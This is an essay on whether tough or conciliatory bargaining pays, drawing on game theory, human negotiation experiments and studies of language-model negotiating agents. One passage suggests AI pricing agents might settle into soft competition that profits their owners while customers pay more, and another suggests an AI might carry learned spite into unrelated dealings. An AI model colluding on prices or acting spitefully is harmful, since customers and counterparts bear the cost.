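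In chicken, a version of the hawk-dove game, two drivers head straight at each other, and a crash is the worst result for both. Each does best to drive straight if the other has a reputation for swerving, and to swerve if the other clearly won't. A driver known to always swerve therefore avoids the crash but does worse than the other driver, even against someone who would have swerved for a firmer opponent.

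Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* explains commitment with the example of a driver who can gain by removing the steering wheel. This works only if the other driver sees it and nobody can put the wheel back in time.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) applied the same idea to bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would now leave the buyer $1,001 worse off than not buying. A seller who learns of the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

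Such commitments can fail. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Both sides might also commit at once. If they bargain by letter, each may post a binding offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale.

A negotiator who works for someone else can make commitment easier. Schelling points out that a principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them. A firm could try this with an AI agent by publishing the agent's price limit and giving the agent no power to exceed it. But the firm could also rewrite the limit in seconds, so a seller may hold out until it does.

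Losing the power to concede can also protect people who would otherwise give in. Schelling notes that England once treated paying off pirates as a serious crime. The secret ballot works similarly, because there is little point in threatening voters who can't prove how they voted. He also describes trade negotiators who may discuss only the tariffs on cheese and cars. The other side can't easily extract concessions by threatening to raise a third tariff, because these negotiators can't discuss it. A conciliatory purchasing agent could likewise be free to give way on delivery dates but have no authority over price.

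### When softness brings softness

In the 1980s, economists studying company managers found that whether a known soft disposition invites pressure depends on how firms compete, although the game of Chicken suggests that it always does. John Vickers published an early model in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas then compared firms that choose how much to produce with firms that choose prices. In each model, owners can gain by giving managers a goal other than profit, because rivals respond to that goal.

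Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and each manager decides how many units to produce. The price starts at $12 and falls by $1 for each unit the two firms make. If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns q(8 − q) from making q units, which is highest when q is also 4. Two managers who care only about profit therefore each make 4 units, sell them at $4 apiece and earn $16.

Now one owner offers its manager a bonus of $3 per unit sold, and the rival knows about it. The manager acts as if the price were $3 higher and makes 6 units. The rival's best reply is to cut back to 3. The price falls to $3, so the firm with the tough manager earns $18 and its rival earns $9. (These profits leave out the bonus, which the owner can recover by lowering the manager's salary.)

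A soft manager gets the opposite result. If the owner charges the manager $3 per unit sold, the manager makes only 2 units and the rival expands to 5. The soft firm earns $10 and the rival $25. The rival is exploiting the soft manager, since it would have made only 4 units against a neutral one.

The rival's owner can also offer a bonus. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both settle on $2.40 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units, sells them at $2.40 each and earns $11.52, down from the original $16. Neither owner would drop the bonus alone, because that firm would then earn only $10.24. Customers benefit because they get more of the product at a lower price.

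The result changes if the firms sell similar but not identical products and compete on price. Suppose each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. Neutral managers charge $4, sell 8 units and earn $32 per firm. If one owner charges its manager about 54 cents per unit sold, that manager raises the price to $4.29. The rival then finds it profitable to raise its own price to $4.07. The soft firm earns $32.14 and the rival $33.15.

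The soft firm comes away with less than its rival but more than it would have earned with a neutral manager. Toughness has the opposite effect here. A manager with a 54-cent bonus cuts the price to $3.71, and the rival follows to $3.93. The tough firm beats its rival, $31.57 to $30.87, but would have earned more by staying neutral. The profits, with the firm that changes its manager's incentives listed first, are:

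| Managers | Choosing quantities | Choosing prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Both neutral** | $16, $16 | $32, $32 |
| **One tough, one neutral** | $18, $9 | $31.57, $30.87 |
| **One soft, one neutral** | $10, $25 | $32.14, $33.15 |
| **Each owner chooses the best incentive given the other's** | $11.52, $11.52 | $33.32, $33.32 |

Quantities are strategic substitutes in this example, because each firm does best to produce less when it expects the other to produce more. Prices are strategic complements, because each firm does best to charge more when it expects the other to do the same.

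When both owners in the second market soften their managers, customers pay $4.36 instead of $4 and each firm sells fewer units. Sklivas says that, compared with markets where managers simply maximize profit, price competition ends up closer to collusion and quantity competition closer to perfect competition. AI pricing agents that avoid competing hard with each other could last because they make money for their owners, but shoppers would not benefit.

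The gain from softness is small compared with the $36 each firm could earn if both charged $6. It also depends on products differing enough that a slightly more expensive seller keeps most of its customers. When products are nearly identical, undercutting by a cent can take most of the sales, as it did when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its rivals on Vending-Bench.

Fershtman and Judd also found that owners stay closer to rewarding profit alone when they are unsure of their costs. In Miller and Pazgal's (2001) *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, the outcome is the same whether firms choose prices or quantities, provided owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, for example by basing pay on a mix of the firm's profit and its rival's. The contrast in the table therefore depends partly on owners being limited to a simple bonus or charge.

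Haggling over a single price is closer to the quantity example. In the earlier purchasing case, the seller raised its opening price from $120 to $160 once it knew the buyer split the difference. Avoiding a price war is closer to the second example, so the same agent could lose money by conceding to suppliers but make money by showing restraint toward competitors.

### Why a small bias can pay

A disposition directly lowers an agent's earnings, because the agent no longer takes the most profitable action available. It also affects earnings indirectly, because the other side changes its behavior. When the disposition is slight, the direct loss is much smaller than the indirect effect.

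A 30-cent bonus in the quantity example shows why. If the rival doesn't know about the bonus and keeps making 4 units, the manager makes 4.15 and the firm loses about 2 cents. If the rival does know, it cuts back and the firm gains 38 cents. More generally, a hidden bonus of b dollars costs the firm b²/4, while a known one changes its profit by 4b/3 − 2b²/9. When b is small, b² is tiny, so the gain from the rival's reaction outweighs the cost.

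In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) used this reasoning against the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman's argument that competition removes firms that don't maximize profit. Heifetz and his coauthors proved that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias earns an agent more than having none. So if higher-earning types spread, the population will not end up made up entirely of agents that care only about their own payoffs.

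The proof assumes that agents can adjust their actions by small amounts, that payoffs change smoothly as they do, and that agents meet at random and see each other's dispositions perfectly. It also assumes that they reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent could do better by its own standards by changing only its own action. The theorem doesn't specifically support altruism, because it also covers spite. If a little altruism helps in a given game, a little spite typically hurts, and vice versa.

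*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a rule for whether a known soft disposition draws concessions or pressure. Applied to altruism and spite, the rule favors altruism when actions are strategic complements and spite when they are substitutes. An altruist shifts its action in whichever direction helps the other side. With complements, the other side responds by shifting in the same direction, which helps the altruist, while with substitutes it shifts in the opposite direction, which hurts the altruist.

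They also show that selection can produce biased agents without an owner designing them. In a game almost the same as the quantity example, managers differ in how high they think the price would be if nobody produced anything. Those who overestimate it produce more, and their rivals respond by producing less. The population converges to a single degree of optimism whatever the initial mixture of types. As the two products become identical, the managers' overestimate approaches $2.40, the same as the bonus the two owners chose.

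### When altruism earns more

Helmut Bester and Werner Güth made the best-known case for altruism in 1998, and Alex Possajennikov extended their model to spite two years later. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton summarize both in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*. In the model, two agents each choose an action, such as how much effort to put into a shared project. An agent that chooses a while its partner chooses b earns a(m + kb − a). The number k is positive if one agent's effort helps the other and negative if it hurts.

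Let m be 12 and k be 1/2. Two selfish partners each choose 8 and earn 64. The stable disposition turns out to be one that values each point the partner earns at k/(2 − k) of a point of its own, which is one-third here. Two such altruists each choose 9 and earn 67.5. The row player's earnings are:

| | Against a selfish agent | Against an altruist |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | 64 | 66.94 |
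| **Altruist** | 64.26 | 67.5 |

With either kind of partner, the altruist earns more than a selfish agent would with the same partner, so altruism can spread from a single individual and resist selfish newcomers. When an altruist meets a selfish agent, the altruist still earns less, 64.26 to 66.94. But the selfish agent isn't exploiting it, because it puts in slightly more effort with an altruist than with another selfish agent.

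When k is −1, as in the quantity example, the stable weight is minus one-third, so selection leads each firm to count a dollar of its rival's profit as a 33-cent loss. Two of these spiteful firms make 4.5 units each and earn $13.50 each instead of $16.

### What happens when dispositions are hidden

These results depend on each side knowing the other's disposition. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared populations where agents can see each other's preferences with populations where they can't. When preferences are hidden, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as if everyone cared only about real payoffs. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

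When preferences are visible and any preferences can arise, only efficient outcomes can be stable. The reason is what Arthur Robson called the secret handshake. Suppose everyone defects, and a few newcomers appear who defect against the established agents but cooperate when they recognize each other. They get 1 point against the established agents, as everyone else does, but 3 points with one another, so they spread.

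*Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) showed that this apparent advantage for conciliation among agents who can read each other depends on Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's assumption that agents care about what happens but not about whom they are facing. If agents can also treat opponents differently by type, the established ones can recognize newcomers and punish them. Almost any outcome can then last, as long as it treats both sides the same and gives them more than the lowest payoff an opponent could force on them.

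In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 point. Agents that cooperate at random half the time average 2.25 with each other, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. They can still keep out more cooperative newcomers by always defecting against anyone unlike themselves. Visible dispositions therefore make conciliation possible but also help a less cooperative population defend itself.

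How much each observation reveals may matter more than how often agents observe each other. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even rare observations that fully reveal the other side's preferences can destabilize a population playing a strict Nash equilibrium, in which anyone who switches strategy alone does worse. *A note on evolution of preferences* reports that all such equilibria are stable if each observation reveals almost nothing, however frequent the observations. An occasional thorough inspection of an AI agent could therefore do more to destabilize an equilibrium than many vague impressions.

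Small biases have the best chance of surviving when agents have partial knowledge of each other's dispositions. Heifetz and colleagues analyzed an example with three kinds of imperfect information: agents see dispositions only some of the time, see them with errors, or must give up some of their payoff to signal them. Biased agents survived under almost all conditions in each case. In the quantity example, a 30-cent bonus raises average profit if a neutral rival knows about it in more than 6% of encounters, while a $3 bonus does so only if the rival knows in more than 53%. Most of these models match agents at random, but *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that preferences also affect whom agents deal with.

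### Refusing to react

A spiteful agent gains only because its rival gives way. Suppose a firm with the spiteful weight of one-third meets a neutral rival that adjusts to it. The spiteful firm makes 4.8 units and earns $17.28, while its rival cuts back to 3.6 units and earns $12.96. If the rival instead always makes 4 units, it earns $13.33 and the spiteful firm earns $15.56. The rival does better by ignoring the spite, and the spiteful firm earns less than the $16 it could have earned by being neutral.

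DiGiovanni and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, object that the standard models leave out agents like this rival, which follow a fixed rule whatever the other side is like. When the models include such agents, dispositions other than altruism and spite can also last. If working out a tailored reply lowers an agent's payoff even slightly, the only stable strategy in a single game is to keep playing the ordinary Nash equilibrium, as the firm that always makes 4 units does.

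But agents usually face many different games, and learning a separate rule for each may be harder than applying one disposition to all of them. The researchers simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of Bester and Güth's game, one where effort helped the other side and one where it hurt them. When the penalty for using separate rules was high enough, general altruism or spite returned. An even mix of the two versions led to mild altruism.

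An uneven mix of games could produce harsher agents. In one set of simulations, most games offered a weak mutual benefit and the rest involved strong rivalry. The agents were spiteful once about a tenth of the games were rivalrous, and adding more made little difference. A general-purpose AI might similarly learn toughness in a few intense contests and carry it into dealings where cooperation would work better.

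DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that the penalty on complicated strategies their simulations require may seem unrealistically high. They suggest that the argument could still apply to AI trained by reinforcement learning, because developers often penalize such strategies and neural networks tend to favor simple ones. But a company can give a language model different instructions for each task, which may make separate rules easy to add. Its agent could then be firm with suppliers and gentle with competitors, with no general disposition carrying over from one to the other.

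### Reading an AI agent

A counterpart may learn a lot about an AI agent from knowing which model it uses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of simulated supply chains, compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's most capable model was also the weakest seller against other companies' top models, keeping 27% of the surplus, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini. A buyer who learns that a supplier uses Qwen therefore has good reason to open with a low offer.

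Many models are available to anyone, so a counterpart can also practice against them. The study recommends that firms simulate the exact pairing of models before letting an agent bargain for them. A supplier could cheaply and secretly run the same simulation to find out which opening price a customer's model tends to accept. People rarely get to rehearse against a copy of the person they will face.

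Changing an agent's tone may not hide its disposition. When the researchers let agents exchange only numbers, the differences between companies' models persisted, although some models' shares of the surplus shifted. The share won by GPT-5-mini buyers, for example, rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A counterpart could therefore learn about an agent from its offers even if its messages revealed nothing.

A counterpart that knows which model it faces still doesn't know the owner's instructions. An owner can set a firm price limit for a soft model or tell a tough one to settle quickly. Updates can also make old test results misleading. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that agents often have reason to misrepresent what they want. If a soft agent can imitate a firm one perfectly without giving anything up, the counterpart learns nothing from apparent firmness, and the results for hidden dispositions apply.

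### Choosing how patient an agent should be

Owners can choose some of an agent's disposition when they deploy it, including its patience. Patience is important because an agent in a hurry tends to accept worse terms. Economists measure it by the share of a deal's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. At 0.9, waiting a round reduces the deal's value by 10%.

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers and know each other's patience. If the buyer offers first, its share of the surplus is (1 − s)/(1 − bs), where b is the buyer's patience and s is the seller's. Against a seller with patience 0.9, the buyer gets 53% if its own patience is 0.9, 27% if it is 0.7, and 16% if it is 0.4. Known impatience therefore invites pressure in this model, and an owner might want an agent that seems more patient than the owner is.

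*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested this by separating the patience in an agent's instructions from the owner's actual cost of delay. In 2,700 negotiations, the researchers set one agent's patience at 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other's at 0.9. Both agents knew both numbers. In the main experiment, these announced levels of patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus. Rubinstein's simple formula doesn't strictly apply here because the buyer knew more than the seller about demand.

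The best setting varied with the role and the model. When owners had a true patience of 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if their instructions stated that value. As buyers, only four did, and the other five earned more when they were instructed to be less patient than their owners. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 units of payoff from a setting of 0.7, and GPT-5-mini gained 234. For scale, a typical quantity times a typical price is a few hundred.

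When the owner's true patience was 0.7, exaggerating it helped more often. Seven of the nine models did better as sellers with a setting of 0.9. As buyers, four models did best with the true value, three with a higher one and two with a lower one.

So apparent softness sometimes raised payoffs, contrary to the simple theory, possibly because less patient buyers settled before delay used up the gains. Agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The size of the benefit may be overstated, because the researchers compared three settings and picked the best after seeing the results. But statistical tests did confirm that the settings led to different payoffs.

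Real counterparts seldom know exactly how patient an agent is, and the study didn't test negotiations where this was secret. Commercial systems also tend to give agents price ranges and fallback rules instead of a number for patience. In the study, removing that number lengthened bargaining from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 but didn't change the ranking of the companies' models.

The experiment also varied only one side's setting at a time. If exaggerating patience helps one seller, its customers can respond by changing their own agents' instructions. In the quantity example, one firm earned $18 by being tough while its rival stayed neutral, but each firm earned $11.52 once the rival's owner responded.

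## Do tough human negotiators do better than soft ones?

In experiments where people haggle once over a single price, tough negotiators usually get better deals than soft ones. They also fail to reach a deal more often, and their counterparts are less satisfied. People tend to exploit negotiators who cooperate no matter what. Soft negotiators do better if they match the other side's concessions. Toughness seems to matter less when there are several things to negotiate.

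### Partners who never fight back

In the 1960s, psychologists tested whether a pacifist could win over a selfish opponent by example. One early study was *The effectiveness of pacifist strategies in bargaining games* (Shure, Meeker and Hansford, 1965). *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation* (Keiffer and Deutsch, 1967) lists it among six studies, going back to 1958, in which competitive or self-interested people exploited a partner who always cooperated.

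Keiffer and Deutsch then tested 192 people from Columbia University's Teachers College and an actors' union. Participants played the prisoner's dilemma in blocks of 30 rounds and thought they faced a new stranger in each block. In three of the four blocks, the partner actually followed a fixed rule: always cooperate, always defect, or play tit-for-tat. In the basic version, each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and lost 10 if both defected, while a lone defector gained 20 and the partner lost 20 (Deutsch 1966, *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries*).

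The researchers also asked participants what they expected the partner to do, and measured exploitation as how often people defected when they expected cooperation. In five of the six versions of the game, people most often exploited the partner who always cooperated and least often exploited the one who played tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat also drew more cooperation. In four versions, people even cooperated more with each other than with the partner who always cooperated.

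The exception was a version that described the same payoffs as the basic version differently. Cooperating earned a participant 10 cents and left the partner's earnings unchanged, while defecting earned 20 cents and cost the partner 30. With this description, people exploited the unconditional cooperator least. Keiffer and Deutsch suggest that it led people to start by cooperating, and that the partner's steady cooperation then rewarded them for it. Unconditional softness may therefore work with people who are already inclined to cooperate.

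The results for any single version are shaky. Participants' earlier partners affected how they played later, so the researchers analyzed only each person's first 30 rounds. That left six people, or six small groups, for each combination of game and partner.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more cooperative, although critics often object that experiments like this involve too little money. In another experiment that Deutsch describes, people cooperated in 9.2 of 20 rounds when playing for imaginary dollars and in only 6.3 when the dollars were real. Raising the real stakes from 5 cents to a dollar made almost no difference. But *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1967) reports that people at eight sites in Europe and the United States bargained more cooperatively for money than for points.

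Later studies looked at what might protect a pacifist. *Pacifist bargaining tactics* (Meeker and Shure, 1969) examined the influence of outsiders. *The Effectiveness of a Pacifist Strategy in Conflict Resolution* (Reychler, 1979) tested eight factors that together explained more than half of the variation in opponents' behavior. Opponents were less violent and exploitative when they felt close to the pacifist, knew the pacifist's intentions, had to justify their actions afterward, or were in the presence of a third party who took sides. A purchasing agent that deals with strangers online would have few of these protections.

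In Reychler's experiment, the two strongest predictors of how participants treated the pacifist were their image of the pacifist and cues about how the experimenter expected them to behave. Some participants may therefore have acted as they thought the experiment required, so it is hard to know how they would treat a pacifist elsewhere.

### Protecting oneself without punishing

Deutsch and his colleagues also compared different responses to aggression. They used a game in which players could help each other, cooperate, look after themselves, defend themselves or attack. One player in each pair secretly worked for the researchers and followed a fixed strategy:

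| Strategy | Response to a threat or attack | Response to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Turn the other cheek** | Reward the attacker | Cooperate |
| **Nonpunitive** | Defend without threatening or striking back | Cooperate |
| **Deterrent** | Threaten, and counterattack if attacked | Cooperate |

Keiffer and Deutsch reported that the nonpunitive strategy drew the most cooperation. Deutsch concluded that the best response to hostility is to keep the other side from gaining by it, without being hostile in return.

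In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can protect itself only by defecting, which also hurts its partner. Businesses can often protect themselves without retaliating. For example, a buyer whose supplier keeps delivering late can order from someone else instead of suing. A conditionally conciliatory agent therefore doesn't have to retaliate, as tit-for-tat does, as long as it has some other way to stop its losses.

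The researchers also tested "reformed sinners", who behaved aggressively for 15 rounds and then suddenly disarmed. Some then turned the other cheek, and others followed the nonpunitive strategy.

Deutsch reports a second experiment designed to correct several flaws in the first. Men and women had been unevenly spread across the strategies. The researchers had also discarded many participants who cooperated so much that they never saw how the accomplice responded to aggression. Because the first results matched their expectations so closely, the researchers automated the second experiment to limit their own influence on it. The results were very similar, except that reformed sinners who turned the other cheek drew less cooperation than before.

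These experiments measured how much cooperation each strategy drew from the other player, not how much it earned. An accomplice with a fixed strategy also couldn't change it when an opponent took advantage, as a real negotiator might.

Some evidence also counts against costly punishment, where one player gives up money to make another lose more. Medical Xpress (2008) describes an experiment in which pairs of students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishment as a third option. The five highest earners never punished, and the lowest earners tended to punish most. Successful players responded to defection much as tit-for-tat does. Punishment may not have caused all of the low earnings, since players with uncooperative partners would have earned less and had more reason to punish. Still, allowing punishment didn't raise the group's average earnings.

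### Osgood's announced concessions

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to back out of the arms race without either side surrendering. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession, invites the other to respond, and carries it out on schedule even without a promise in return. Throughout the process, it keeps enough weapons to defend itself. If the other side responds in kind, the first side makes a larger concession. If the other side takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to cancel the advantage and tries again later.

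A buyer could use Osgood's method to end a quarrel with a supplier. It might announce that it will pay the next invoice in 15 days instead of 30 and say it hopes for faster deliveries. If deliveries speed up, it places a larger order. If the supplier raises its prices instead, the buyer goes back to paying in 30 days. Tit-for-tat can't end a quarrel once both sides are defecting, but Osgood's method could, and its first concession is small enough that the buyer can afford to lose it.

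Reychler found that opponents behaved better when they knew a pacifist's intentions, which supports announcing concessions in advance. *Modes of Conflict Resolution and Stable Outcomes* (Santa-Barbara, 1971), a doctoral thesis, supports combining concessions with resistance. It analyzed how pairs of people playing the prisoner's dilemma and chicken settled into lasting cooperation or conflict. In the pairs that came to cooperate, one player signaled goodwill by cooperating more often than the other, but the players also retaliated against uncooperative moves. Pairs that ended up in conflict signaled badly, lacked firmness, or both. But Santa-Barbara observed these strategies instead of assigning them, so the successful pairs may have differed in other ways too.

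Evidence from real disputes supports the same conclusion. *Influence Strategies, Success, and War* examined 20 serious disputes between states in the twentieth century and sorted the states' strategies into bullying, appeasing, reciprocating, and trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, especially against a bully. The stakes were far higher than in any laboratory study, and researchers did not script either side's behavior. However, 20 disputes is a small sample, and states may be more willing to reciprocate in disputes that are already easier to settle.

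Leiden University's *Give peace a chance* (2024) describes doctoral research by the psychologist Lennart Reddmann, who found that people mostly attack when resources are scarce and they have no other way to gain. Giving both sides a peaceful alternative can reduce attacks, but the attacking side benefits most. The defender may still be better off than in a fight.

### Hard and soft bargaining over a price

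*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of bargaining where one side's gain is the other's loss. Tough negotiators earned more, based on 135 estimates of how strategy affected economic results. Soft negotiators did better on how people felt about the negotiation and each other, though only 30 estimates covered this.

Tough negotiators did best when they could see their counterpart, when the counterpart was male and when the researchers told them to maximize their own results. They also did best when they knew the range of prices both sides could accept. This last result makes sense because a negotiator who knows the counterpart's limit can push close to it without losing the deal.

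Hüffmeier's team used Osgood's ideas to predict when soft bargaining would work better. As predicted, soft negotiators earned most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions. The team also expected soft bargaining to do better than tough bargaining when impasses were risky and costly, but it didn't.

The failed prediction may still be consistent with the hawk-dove game, where more harmful fights leave fewer hawks. Hawks suffer that harm only when they meet each other, and most people in these experiments may have been willing to give way, perhaps even more so when they stood to lose more from an impasse.

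The best evidence on how much toughness helps negotiators concerns opening offers. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 estimates from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, ambitious openers did better than moderate ones by 1.14 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ambitious opener gets a better deal than a randomly chosen moderate one about 79% of the time. Making the first offer had a smaller benefit of 0.42 standard deviations, so by the same calculation a negotiator who makes the first offer does better than one who doesn't about 62% of the time.

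These are averages, and the effects vary widely between settings. For ambitious openings, the researchers estimate that the true effect in about 80% of comparable studies lies between −0.12 and 2.40 standard deviations. A high demand therefore helps in most settings, but in a few it makes no difference or slightly backfires.

High opening offers seem to influence counteroffers mainly by making the other side think of reasons the offer might be justified. Petrowsky and colleagues reached this conclusion after comparing eight possible explanations in two further experiments with 2,121 people. For example, someone who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 may start thinking about its large yard and modern bathrooms.

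### The deals that toughness loses

An analysis that counts only completed deals leaves out any profit that tough negotiators lose when deals fall through. Suppose one seller closes ten deals at $30 profit each, while a tougher one closes six at $40 and loses the other four. The tougher seller earns more per completed deal but less in total, $240 compared with $300.

Most research on first offers has this problem. Only seven of the studies that Petrowsky's team combined provided usable data on impasses. In those studies, ambitious openings increased impasses by 0.42 standard deviations, or roughly double the odds of failure by a common conversion. If 10% of negotiations would fail after a moderate opening, about 19% would fail after an ambitious one.

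Whether that is worth the risk depends on how often negotiations fail anyway and what each failure costs. Suppose a moderate opening earns $30 on each completed deal. To earn the same on average after allowing for the extra impasses, an ambitious opening would have to earn:

| Failures after a moderate opening | Failures after an ambitious opening | Profit needed per deal | Profit needed if each failure also costs $20 |
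|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 19% | $33 | $36 |
| **20%** | 35% | $37 | $41 |
| **30%** | 48% | $40 | $47 |

If one standard deviation in profit is $10, an ambitious opening would raise the average profit per deal to about $41. That increase more than makes up for the additional lost deals when failures are rare, but not when 30% of negotiations fail even after a moderate opening and each failure costs another $20. The calculation is rough because the price and impasse figures come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that ambitious openings are often more profitable in one-off sales.

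Making few and small concessions also leads to more impasses. Two of three earlier experiments found this, but they had only 16 to 24 people per group, who exchanged numbers but couldn't discuss them. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) reports a larger and more realistic test, in which an accomplice followed different patterns of concessions. Smaller concessions clearly led to more impasses. Participants became angry and decided that the accomplice didn't really want a deal.

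The experiment also tested separately how much the accomplice conceded and whether they returned the participants' concessions. The extra impasses came from the amount conceded, not from the failure to return concessions. This somewhat complicates Hüffmeier's result on matching. Matching may help soft negotiators more by keeping them from giving away too much than by satisfying the other side's sense of fairness.

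Experiments may also make impasses unusually rare. Mertes and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes pay participants for reaching agreement, penalize them for failing, or strongly hint that they should make a deal. People already dislike walking away, and even experienced negotiators often accept a deal worse than their alternative. This reluctance benefits tough negotiators, who would lose some of that benefit against an AI agent that reliably leaves when the price passes its limit.

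Most of these experiments also end after one negotiation, so they don't measure the business a negotiator loses when an unhappy counterpart doesn't come back. In Petrowsky's analysis, ambitious openings lowered counterparts' satisfaction by 0.40 standard deviations. A small loss of repeat business can outweigh a large gain on each deal. For example, a moderate negotiator who earns $30 a deal and has a 90% chance of another deal after each one can expect to earn $300 in total. A tough negotiator who earns $40 a deal can expect less than that if the chance of another deal falls below about 87%.

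### Friendly words and real concessions

A negotiator can write warmly or curtly whether or not they make large concessions. Experiments by Martha Jeong and colleagues, published in 2019 and described by HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, tried to separate the effect of wording from that of the offers. The researchers posed as buyers and messaged people selling iPhones on Craigslist, a classified ads site. Firm messages led to larger discounts than warm ones. In a laboratory experiment, pairs bargained over an antique sugar bowl, and warm buyers paid about 15% more than firm ones.

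Independent raters saw the firm buyers as more dominant, which suggests that sellers took friendliness as a sign of weakness. The buyers didn't realize this. They felt they should be friendly and expected friendliness to get them a better deal.

Firm wording had no measurable effect on how satisfied sellers were or how much they enjoyed the negotiation. But ambitious offers lowered satisfaction in Petrowsky's analysis, and small concessions made people angry in Mertes's experiment, so people seem to resent bad terms more than a firm tone. A negotiator who wants to keep a good relationship might do better to write firmly and offer fair terms than to write warmly and demand a lot.

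This could matter for AI agents because training may make them friendly by default. Miceli-Barone's trained agents bargained harder while their messages stayed pleasant. If a human seller takes such messages as a sign of weakness, the agent could get worse prices than the same offers would get in a less friendly tone, even if it isn't conciliatory. But the phone and sugar bowl experiments involved strangers haggling over one item, so they are weak evidence about whether warmth helps with repeat customers.

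### Bargaining over several things

Most of the evidence for toughness comes from bargaining over a single price. The studies in Petrowsky's meta-analysis involved an average of 1.6 issues, and Hüffmeier's covered only bargaining where one side's gain was the other's loss. Petrowsky and colleagues found that first offers had smaller effects, both good and bad, in more complex negotiations.

One reason is that a concession may help the other side more or less than it hurts the person making it. Suppose each week's delay in delivery costs a buyer $2 and saves the supplier $10. If the buyer accepts a three-week delay in return for $15 off the price, the buyer gains $9 and the supplier gains $15. A tough buyer who refuses to move on either price or delivery would miss this deal. A soft buyer who accepts the delay without asking for anything would lose $6, and the supplier would gain $30.

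Openness about priorities makes such trades easier to find, but it also gives counterparts a new way to exploit a soft negotiator. Suppose a job candidate and a recruiter both want the candidate to work in the same city, but only the recruiter knows this. The recruiter can pretend to prefer another city, then feign reluctance in giving it up and ask for a lower salary in return. An opening offer can reveal this kind of information, so going first is sometimes a disadvantage. A conciliatory negotiator can avoid much of the risk by offering a trade instead of a free concession, so that the counterpart has to give something up before learning more.

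## Do tough language-model agents do better in bargaining?

Tough language-model agents often get better terms when they reach a deal, as tough people do, but they don't always earn more overall. In the largest competition, friendly agents closed more deals and earned more in total, although assertive agents also did well at haggling over a price. In a strategy game, telling an agent to demand more raised its win rate. In a market for used belongings, aggressive instructions had no measurable effect, while a more capable model got better prices whether buying or selling. The results differ partly because the studies vary in what agents lose when a deal fails, whom they bargain with and how researchers score them.

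### The closing rate that toughness needs

Suppose a tough agent gets 60% of the surplus in each deal but closes only 70% of its negotiations, while a soft agent gets 45% and closes 95%. If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the tough agent averages 0.60 × 0.70, or 42% of the surplus per negotiation, and the soft agent averages 0.45 × 0.95, or 42.75%. The tough agent would match the soft one if it closed 71.25% of its negotiations, which is just over one more deal per hundred negotiations.

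Failure can also have a cost, such as a delay, or a value, such as the chance to deal with someone else. If a failed negotiation is worth a share v of the surplus, the tough agent breaks even at a closing rate of (0.4275 − 0.95v)/(0.60 − v):

| Value of a failed negotiation, as a share of the surplus | Closing rate the tough agent needs |
|---|---|
| **−20%** | 77% |
| **−10%** | 75% |
| **0** | 71% |
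| **10%** | 67% |
| **20%** | 59% |
| **30%** | 48% |

An agent with good alternatives can therefore afford to be much tougher than one whose principal urgently needs the deal.

The scoring method can also change which agent looks better. The soft agent is ahead only if the score includes failed negotiations. If the score is an agent's lead over its counterpart, the tough agent averages 14 percentage points ahead per negotiation and the soft agent averages 9.5 points behind.

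### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University ran a competition modeled on Axelrod's tournaments (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. In the final round, each of 197 agents met every other agent in both roles. They haggled over the price of a chair and negotiated rental and employment contracts with several terms. This round and an earlier one included 180,098 negotiations in total.

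Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and dominance (being assertive and pushing for one's own interests). The same instructions could score high on both.

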